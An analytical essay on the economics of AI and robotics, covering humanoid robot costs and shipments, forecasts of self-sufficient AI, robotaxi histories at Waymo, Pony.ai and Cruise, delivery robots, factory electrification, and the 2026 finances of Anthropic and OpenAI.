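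### What a humanoid costs and how long it must last

The most detailed public cost figures come from a Bank of America forecast, reported in March in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank estimated that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and would fall below $17,000 by 2030. Western companies were spending $90,000 to $100,000 to build each of their trial robots. Unitree's small G1, sold mainly for research and teaching, is priced at only $13,500, and the Norwegian company 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month.

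American buyers can't simply choose the cheapest humanoid robot, because the United States has banned imports of Chinese models over data security fears, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026).

How long the robot lasts can matter more than its price. The next table uses the earlier example of the warehouse robot, which works at 70% of a person's speed and costs $10 an hour for energy, repairs, computing and supervision. Only the purchase cost and working life change, and the robot has to beat a wage bill of $26 an hour.

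| Purchase cost | Lasts 1,250 hours | Lasts 5,000 hours | Lasts 15,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $54 an hour | $24 an hour | $18 an hour |
| $95,000 | $123 an hour | $41 an hour | $23 an hour |

A $95,000 robot that lasts 15,000 hours is slightly cheaper per hour than a $35,000 one that lasts 5,000. The $35,000 figure also understates the cost of the Chinese robot, because it covers parts but not assembly, set-up or the seller's profit. Someone who rented 1X's robot and used it for 160 hours a month would pay about $3 an hour. If the rent covered repairs, 1X would bear the cost of breakdowns instead of the user.

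### Who buys them

Bank of America also forecast that companies would ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months, including about 16,000 from July to September. Reaching 90,000 would take about 52,000 more in the last three months, over three times the July to September figure. Counterpoint expected a little over 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, expected nearly 60,000 and revenue of $1.6 billion, or about $27,000 per robot.

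The bank's forecast therefore looks much too high, though the counts are uncertain. World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that put the figure for China at over 40,000 in the first half of the year alone. Counterpoint put the worldwide figure for those six months at about 22,000. The two counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid or a shipment. If the higher count is right, 90,000 is possible.

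In Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026, over 60% of these robots went to entertainment, research, teaching and collecting training data rather than to doing a worker's job. Another 19% guided visitors and shoppers, 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots, some of them for trials. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but "commercial" could include entertainment, such as dancing at a shopping centre.

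A robot on display can still be worth buying. AGIBOT expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and they may well bring in visitors. But a robot that people pay to look at doesn't have to be cheaper than a worker, so its sales are weak evidence that robots can do ordinary jobs at a profit.

Bank of America had also cited a projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories would make up 72% of installations by 2027. These sites made up 18% in the first half of 2026, and growth in the next quarter came mainly from parks, shops and public places. Counterpoint expects a clearer rise in industrial use in the first half of 2027.

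### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself running and growing if every person died, with robots operating the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. This is a far more demanding goal than a profitable robot. Cotra thinks such self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

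Cotra asks whether good robot hands are impossible today or merely unprofitable, and whether $100 million would be enough to build one. Lee suspects that steel and plastic may be the wrong materials. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Similarly, a robot's finger can't heal after a cut as a human's can. DeepMind's gains with an unchanged hand support Cotra's view of what robots can do, but there is too little evidence on how long hands last to settle Lee's point.

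Lee's worry about worn-out motors applies here too, since a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether, once robot bodies were good enough, it would be right to extrapolate from production that doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as factories make more of a product, but said this wouldn't show how often robots would break down.

Annual production, about 50,000 robots in 2026, would pass 100 million after eleven years of doubling, or after seven if it kept tripling, as it roughly did that year. Cotra's ten years are therefore arithmetically possible, provided customers want that many robots. Demand from theme parks and laboratories can't grow that far, so most of the robots would have to do ordinary work well enough to justify their price.

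They also differ over how many people AI would still need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough to fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee expects tens of millions, because the leftover jobs are spread across many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He also suspects that much of what chip workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will work it out by trial and error. She also allows for a route without ordinary robots, in which AI invents tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves.

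Lee's 50-year estimate is for AI that could survive alone, not for profitable robots. The simpler machines with human helpers that he expects could be very profitable for buyers and sellers long before then. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong about self-sufficient AI. That rise has begun, but so far most of the robots have gone to stages, laboratories and visitor attractions.

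## Histories of machines that worked before they paid

Driverless taxis have a longer record than humanoid robots, which haven't been at work long enough to show how many years separate a good demonstration from a profitable business. The taxis are embodied AI and replace a paid worker, but their developers didn't have to wait for a body because they could put sensors and a computer on an ordinary car. Their history therefore mostly shows how long it takes to overcome the other two obstacles, building a capable system and deploying it commercially.

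### From a desert race to paid rides

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself along a motorway near Munich. He thinks the idea began to look practical only twenty years later, thanks to DARPA, the American military's research agency. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross about 150 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself, and the best vehicle covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007 six completed the Urban Challenge, driving 60 miles among other traffic on the streets of a disused air force base.

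Google hired several of the engineers and started its own project in January 2009. Brooks rode safely in one of its cars on a California highway in 2012, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone in another through Austin. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo launched a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public there.

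| Obstacle | When robotaxis passed it |
|---|---|
| A good enough body | Before the work began, apart from sensors and computers |
| A system that works in a demonstration | 2007, in the Urban Challenge |
| A system that carries the public with nobody at the wheel | 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix |
| Large numbers of paying customers | 2024 to 2026, as Waymo went from 50,000 to 500,000 rides a week |
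| A car that covers its own running costs | November 2025, according to the Chinese company Pony.ai |
| Investors who have recovered their money | Not by December 2026 |

The length of the wait depends on the starting date. The public could ride in a driverless taxi 33 years after the Munich talk and 13 years after the Urban Challenge. Investors have waited 17 years for a profit since Google began its driverless car project, including six since the rides opened to the public.

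Development and deployment also overlapped. Waymo sold rides for years before it offered the public freeway trips, and it was still improving the software while it built depots and applied for permits. Adding the full development time to the full deployment time would have counted some of those years twice.

### Half a million rides a week

Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in 22 months, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh (2026), in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) reports that the published figure was still "more than 500,000" in October, across 15 American metropolitan areas, and that the target for the end of the year was a million. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at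 roughly 4,000 cars. If the planned 20,000 cars were as busy as today's, they would provide about 2.5 million rides a week.

It is uncertain whether they would be as busy. In California, where the regulator publishes detailed figures, Waymo drove 18% more miles from July to September than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. Its cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars were preparing for new areas, or that a pause in freeway service had spread them out badly. September was a record month, so demand hasn't disappeared, but empty miles use electricity, tyres and staff time without earning a fare.

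A machine that works can still gain and lose permission to operate, as Waymo's freeway rides show. Waymo stopped these rides for more than two months in the spring and summer. On 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones, and the company then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

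Yet by Waymo's own data, its cars are much safer than human drivers. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, as El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports. A low average didn't satisfy a regulator worried about one recurring mistake. A humanoid maker could face the same problem if its robot rarely hurts anyone but sometimes does so in a way no person would.

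### What a driverless ride costs

Driverless cars still require some human labour. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They advise the software when it is unsure but don't drive the cars. About half work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

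Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. The service provided 400,000 rides a week at that time, so each ride needed less than two minutes of a remote assistant's work. A human driver who completes two rides an hour spends 30 minutes on each. Remote help therefore can't be what makes the service lose money, although cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews add to its costs. Hubbard also found that requests for help rose in proportion to miles driven, whether or not anyone was in the car, so cars that carried passengers for more of their miles would need less help per ride.

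The vehicles are getting cheaper too. Waymo's new model, the Ojai, is based on a Chinese van. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, il robotaxi Ojai nato con Zeekr debutta a Denver* puts its full cost at €95,000 to €101,000 including tariffs, compared with about €185,000 for the older Jaguar. CBT News' *Waymo vs Tesla* gives a lower estimate of about $75,000. Both are outside estimates, and both put the new vehicle at about half the cost of the old one.

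The research firm Sacra (2026) estimated that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February, or about $17 a ride. At that price, a car that gives 18 rides a day, roughly the current average, would bring in about $110,000 a year, close to what the car costs. If the car lasts several years, its purchase price isn't the main problem either.

Even so, the losses are large. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller ventures. From July to September 2026, this group's operating loss was $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $372 million (Joshua Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). If half of the loss was Waymo's, Waymo lost about $160 per ride. Most of this money probably went to research, new cities and vehicles not yet in service. Only about 300 of the 3,200 Ojais already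 in the United States were on the road, according to TecnoAndroid.

Costs like these matter less as the number of rides grows, but that number has to grow a great deal. Suppose each ride eventually earns $3 after running costs. At a million rides a week, investors would need about a century to recover just the $16 billion they put into Waymo in February 2026. At 20 million a week, they would need about five years.

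*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, starts from the figure that driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. Waymo was then selling around 150,000 rides a week, which implies a market of about 55 million rides a week. Half a million is still less than 1% of that, and 20 million would be more than a third. The investors are betting that robotaxis will take over a large part of the existing market or make it much bigger.

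### A profitable car in an unprofitable company

Pony.ai has published more than Waymo about what a single car earns. In November 2025 it announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Guangzhou. According to Particle.news' *Pony.ai Reports 72% Q3 Growth, Reaches Guangzhou Breakeven* (2025), this was based on two weeks of commercial service, with about 23 orders per car a day. Two weeks is too short to show how much repairs cost as a car ages. Pony.ai has since announced the same result for Shenzhen, and its fleet has nearly tripled in a year, to 2,768 cars.

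Pony.ai still had an operating loss of $68.7 million from July to September 2026, almost the same as a year before, on revenue of $44.6 million, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) explains that what the cars earn doesn't cover research, launches in new cities or expansion abroad. Much of the revenue growth also came from selling vehicles to partners, who won't order more if they can't fill the cars with passengers.

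Insurers lose money if they misjudge the technology, so their prices give an outside view of it. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its cars now costs about 40% as much as insuring a human-driven taxi, down from about 50% in 2025. Fares in China are low, so a car that covers its costs there should do better in a richer country if the company can get a permit and local running costs aren't too high. The company is therefore looking at European cities with higher fares.

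Its Chinese rival, Baidu's Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Those figures measure the service's reach and don't show whether its rides make money.

### Robots that deliver lunch

Starship's delivery robots had an easier job than driverless taxis. They carry food along pavements at walking pace, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone, and a robot can stop and wait for help when it can't handle a situation. The company started in 2014 and began a large campus service in 2019. By its own count, it had made a million deliveries by early 2021 and nine million by October 2025, when it had about 2,700 robots. It is a real business, but a small one given how long the robots have worked.

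Timothy B. Lee suspected that maintenance and thin margins had slowed it down, and a rough calculation supports him. Even if those 2,700 robots made three million deliveries a year, an assumed fee of $3 per delivery would earn each robot about $9 a day, while a Waymo car earns around $300. A $200 repair would take three weeks of work to pay for. The yearly total is also an assumption, but the example shows how a machine can be reliable enough to use and still earn too little to spread quickly. People also want lunch at about the same time, so a fleet big enough for noon sits idle for much of the afternoon.

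### Forty years of electric motors

Factory electrification is the standard example of a long delay. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster during the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

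The electric motors had worked all along, but the factories were designed for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft, and belts carried its power to every machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, often on several floors, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

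The larger benefit came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new building and engineers who knew how to design it. An owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to tear it down, so the change came only as old factories wore out and new industries grew.

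David's forty years are how long electrification took to raise national productivity. Buyers and sellers of electrical equipment could profit much sooner. General Electric was selling it profitably long before 1920, and a manufacturer who was building a new factory anyway could benefit years before its competitors did. The history of electrification can therefore support an argument that AI will take decades to raise national productivity, but not that companies will wait decades to profit from it.

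Humanoid makers hope to avoid this kind of delay by building robots that fit into buildings designed for people. The early electric factories suggest that such robots may be easier to sell but less valuable, because redesigning a production line around machines could save far more than the wage saved by replacing a worker at the same bench.

### General rules about slow technologies

Brooks draws four time scales from cases like these. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build in months. Going from a well-engineered product to mass use takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use. He argues that people make bad forecasts when they expect everything else to move as fast as the hype.

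His software example is the operating system Unix. Work on it began in 1969, companies were selling versions 15 years later, and Microsoft adopted its free descendant, Linux, only in 2012. This is a fair account of how long dominance took, but it is weaker evidence about profit, because firms were already making money from Unix in the 1980s. His robotaxi dates have the same problem. He compares Waymo's fleet with all the cars in San Francisco, but a taxi company can be very profitable with far fewer cars than that.

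When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. This tendency is a good reason to demand evidence that the cycles have shortened, but it doesn't show that they haven't.

While Brooks mostly gives dates, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect delays. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because inventions take effect only through real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for three hours. AlphaZero could make millions of mistakes without doing harm, but Waymo had to learn on real streets and test each new ability carefully.

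Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test results partly because of a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in actual hospitals. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Where mistakes are dangerous, companies and regulators wait for a track record, which only slow early use can provide.

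The argument works well for taxis and hospitals but less well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers and AI can practise as AlphaZero did. AI has moved fastest in those fields. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that people keep control of AI systems, and they expect safety rules and market pressure to help. A country or company that ignored this advice could therefore move faster than they predict. In a guide to the essay published that September, they added that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable, which allows for sudden changes even if the overall transition is slow.

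### A billion users in under four years

AI without a body has spread on a much larger scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later, over 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. TechCentral.ie reports that Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion users. New users could use these products on phones and computers they already owned, so companies didn't have to build a machine for each of them.

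Waymo has at times grown faster than OpenAI in percentage terms. Its rides doubled about every seven months between May 2024 and March 2026, while OpenAI's users doubled about every ten months between November 2023 and September 2026. But OpenAI had reached 100 million people before November 2023, and Waymo needs another car for roughly every 125 weekly rides it adds.

A weekly user may ask for only one recipe, however. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If the same share of workers used it, the average user had its help for between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the common claim that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, because computers were expensive and their buyers may have used them for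 many more hours.

Improvements to a product can spread slowly even among people who already have it. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of free users had been using its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on a given day. Millions of people had gone months without using these models, which they had to select from a menu. The daily share rose to 7% within days of the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically.

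This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how people change their habits, but it also suggests that the delay could be avoided if AI can do more of the adapting, so that fewer users have to.

### Does a substitute spread faster than a tool?

People who expect rapid change often argue that a substitute for a worker can take over the worker's tasks at once, while a tool makes the worker more productive only after the worker has learned to use it and the firm has rearranged its work. For example, someone who needs a picture for a newsletter can stop hiring illustrators the day an image generator becomes good enough.

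The histories give this argument mixed support:

| Case | Tool or substitute? | What had to change | How fast it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Substitute for the steam engine, then the basis of a new kind of factory | Buildings, layouts and skills | About 40 years to reach half of factory power |
| Delivery robots | Substitute for a courier | Pavement access, repairs and remote help | Thousands of robots after a decade |
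| Robotaxis | Substitute for a driver | Permits, depots, vehicles and remote help | Tenfold in 22 months, starting about 15 years after Google's project began |
| ChatGPT | Mostly a tool | Very little, for casual use | A billion users in under four years |

How much else has to change before anyone can use a machine predicts the delay better than whether it replaces workers, although the fastest case is a tool and two machines that replace workers have taken a long time. A passenger in a Waymo has almost nothing to learn, but the company has to arrange maps, charging and repairs for every city it enters. ChatGPT required almost nothing from casual users, while a bank that wants it to handle loans has to change its records, checks and perhaps legal duties.

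A stronger version of the argument is that a capable enough AI could also do the integration work, writing the connecting software and studying and redesigning the firm's procedures. None of these machines could do that, so their histories can't refute this version. Robotaxis do suggest that construction and regulation would still limit how much such an AI could help. Better software could plan Waymo's depots, but someone would still have to build them, and California would still decide whether Waymo's cars could use the freeway.

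### How these cases were chosen

These four cases are too few to average, and they aren't a random sample. Economists study electrification because its delay was puzzling. Brooks chose his examples to warn against haste. A search for machines that worked before they made money also excludes any that made money immediately. ChatGPT, by contrast, is included because it grew extraordinarily fast.

Any average of how long machines took to become profitable also leaves out the ones that never did. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, which carried paying passengers in San Francisco without drivers. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Unlike Waymo's investors, who may still recover their money, Cruise's will never recover most of theirs.

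Waymo and Pony.ai learned from the same research, bought similar sensors and started selling rides within a few years of each other, so their histories are not two independent measurements of the wait for profit. A humanoid maker could have a shorter wait because it could inherit much of that work, including better cameras, cheaper chips and experience with remote help. It could also have a longer wait, because a humanoid has to do many different jobs to justify its price, while a car only has to drive.

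## What company accounts show about profit

AI without a body is a much bigger business than robotaxis, and its finances have recently become easier to check. In late October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must release before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, so its figures still come from documents that journalists have seen.

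For July to September, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. All three figures are correct, and they differ because each leaves out different costs.

### What counts as revenue

AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies what customers paid for usage over the last 28 days by 13, then adds one month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. This gave $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in revenue from July to September, or about $68 billion a year. The run rate is higher mainly because it covers a more recent period and sales were growing.

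When sales grow this fast, a run rate is a poor measure of the past year's sales. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, but its sales in the last quarter, multiplied by four, come to $8.2 billion.

Run rates can also mislead professionals. Business Today reports that investors put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion in September, when it was about $50 billion. They had guessed $40 billion for August and added the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about. If 70% growth led to $50 billion, the August figure must have been about $29 billion.

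The two companies also count some sales differently. Many customers buy AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which bills them and keeps a share. When a customer spends $1 this way, OpenAI counts only the 20 cents it receives, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (2026). Anthropic counts the whole dollar, then records the provider's share as a marketing cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

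This matters because 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic's fees to them and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that $2.7 billion would lower Anthropic's half-year revenue by about 17%. The same percentage cut would lower its July to September revenue from $17 billion to about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

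Anthropic's revenue is also higher if both companies use Anthropic's method. In April, that method would have added up to $8 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue, or $2 billion a quarter. Even if that amount has since doubled, OpenAI would have had $14 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion. The choice of method doesn't affect profit, because it changes revenue and costs by the same amount.

### The first three quarters of 2026

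| | Anthropic: revenue | Anthropic: adjusted operating result | Anthropic: operating result | OpenAI: revenue | OpenAI: adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | –$0.6bn | –$1.7bn | $5.7bn | – |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $2.2bn | $1.0bn | $6.7bn | –$10.1bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | $2.5bn | –$0.6bn | $10.0bn | –$10.9bn |

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as reported in ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The first-quarter figures are calculated from the nine-month totals. OpenAI's revenue figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, and its loss figures come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

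Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 15%, according to its amended prospectus of 2 November. The prospectus is a better source than the reports that give 11%, including PYMNTS's, because that figure dates from October, before the company had added its third-quarter accounts to the prospectus. The 11% figure was also based on slightly lower revenue.

The adjusted profit is about $3 billion higher than the operating result. It leaves out pay in shares and probably also a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme, which used no cash that quarter. Pay in shares is a real cost because it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. The donations are also a real cost, but they have little to do with whether selling AI is profitable. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

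OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion is an adjusted figure, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*, so it should be compared with Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, not its $567 million loss. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, while Anthropic made 15 cents. Two companies with similar products can therefore have very different results, and neither represents the whole industry.

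### The $42 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $41.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That is nine times its revenue, but most of the loss was not money the company spent.

Anthropic had raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 million, and the shares it could claim later become worth $500 million. The company then has to record a $400 million loss because what it owes has risen in value with its shares, although no money has left its bank account. Hindustan Times reports that revaluations like this made up $34.3 billion of the 2025 loss.

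The operating loss is a better guide to the business. Anthropic's was a little over $8 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That is still a lot for a company with $4.6 billion in revenue. OpenAI's operating loss that year was $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, and its net loss was $60.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

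### What a dollar of sales has to pay for

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers, or about 15 cents for each dollar of sales. A year earlier it had spent 88 cents. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that marketing and fees to partners took another 19 cents, leaving 66 cents. Selling this kind of AI is therefore a strong business if only the costs of serving and finding customers are counted.

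Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion worth of computing, two thirds of its total, for training, research and its own staff. Whether that counts as a running cost depends on how long a model stays useful. A company that designs a good robot might sell it for ten years, but Anthropic earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old, as OnlyCFO points out in *Anthropic’s S-1*. If Anthropic stopped training new models, its customers would probably soon move to a competitor.

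OnlyCFO therefore moved half of the research spending into running costs, which cut what was left of each dollar from 85 cents to about 55. Moving all of it would leave about 26 cents, or 7 cents after partners' fees and marketing. Counting all of it is harsh, since some of the research is for products that don't exist yet.

Anthropic made its first operating profit from April to June, when its sales covered all its operating costs, including research. By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that sales of OpenAI's GPT-5 covered computing but not the research behind the model. Anthropic's profit disappeared in the next quarter, mainly because it needed more computing than it had ordered and bought $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08, then fell to $1.70.

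A shortage of computing is a good sign for a seller, because it means customers want more than the company can supply. But it also makes running costs look low. If the company had plenty of spare chips, it would also have had to cover the cost of idle machines from the same sales.

### Can sales pay for what is on order?

Anthropic has promised to buy or lease more computing capacity to avoid another shortage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts these commitments at $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic has to pay for some of this capacity whether it uses it or not.

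Part of the money comes from the share sale on 19 November. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each and placed another $26 billion worth with companies such as Google and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This raised about $105 billion before fees. The company already had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it now has roughly $237 billion.

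Investors have put in about $246 billion altogether, including the $141 billion raised before the sale. A simple calculation shows what it would take for them to get it back from customers. It makes three assumptions:

- Computing costs $106 billion a year, the average of the commitments up to the end of 2030.
- Everything else takes 40 cents of each dollar of sales, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, leaving out the donations.
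- The computing on order is enough to serve all the customers.

| Revenue a year | Left for computing | After paying for computing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68bn (pace of July to September 2026) | $41bn | –$65bn | The cash runs out in under four years |
| $127bn (analysts' average forecast for 2027) | $76bn | –$30bn | The cash lasts about eight years |
| $195bn (middle of Anthropic's target for 2028) | $117bn | $11bn | Investors wait 22 years |
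| $300bn | $180bn | $74bn | Investors wait just over three years |

Revenue has to reach about $177 billion, 2.6 times the July-to-September pace, before any money is left to pay investors. Beyond that point, the time investors must wait to be paid falls quickly as sales grow, because the computing bill stays the same.

The real bill also starts below the average and rises later, which gives Anthropic time to grow. The company has some room to cut spending. Its contract for Nvidia chips with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The third assumption is the most likely to be wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi expects the company to need more computing than it has ordered, in which case higher sales would bring higher bills.

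Zvi considers Anthropic already profitable because it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year and still held nearly all the money it had ever raised. This fairly describes the past, since by September Anthropic had used only about $9 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A year of adjusted profits at the latest rate would replace that amount, so its spending so far poses little risk to investors. However, the spending it has promised exposes them to a great deal of risk.

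OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion worth of computing by the end of the decade, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. Spread over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue, or run rate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's target, and that growth had stalled since September. OpenAI says that it is still very early in making money from AI and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. But the company loses more than a dollar on every dollar of sales, which makes a few months without growth far more dangerous.

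According to Epoch AI, institutional investors lend the money for Anthropic's computers because the company has promised to pay for them over many years, and suppliers such as Google and Broadcom cover part of the risk. If the expected customers don't come, these lenders and suppliers will bear some of the losses alongside shareholders.

Some investors have already done very well from Anthropic's rising value. The company was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and about $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares. Early backers can sell at a huge profit, but that money comes from other investors who hope the company will do well, not from Anthropic's customers. Valuations vary widely, and the research firm New Constructs valued the company at $150 billion, a tenth of the sale price. Within two weeks of the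 sale, the shares were trading at just under $83 before the market opened, down from a first-day close of $97.17.

### The much smaller accounts of robot makers

The entire humanoid industry is much smaller than either AI company. Smart Analytics Global forecasts $1.6 billion in humanoid sales for 2026, about what Anthropic took in every nine days from July to September.

Only a small part of that comes from employers who need work done. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. At the forecast's average price of $27,000, those would have cost about $110 million, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the same period. The true figure could easily be twice as high, since industrial robots tend to cost more than the small ones sold to schools, but that would still equal only about two days of revenue.

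A robot maker could still be profitable. But since Unitree's G1 goes mainly to research and teaching, a profit at Unitree would show only that the company can build robots cheaply and find buyers. Better evidence would be a maker that earns most of its money from factories, after paying for repairs and replacements, and whose customers buy again.

The average price is also lower than the $35,000 that Bank of America estimated for the parts of a Chinese humanoid in 2025. The two figures probably describe different machines, because small, cheap models like the G1 pull the average price down. The gap is therefore not good evidence that manufacturers lose money on each robot.

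### Whether the customers gain

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900, and around 250 paid at least $10 million.

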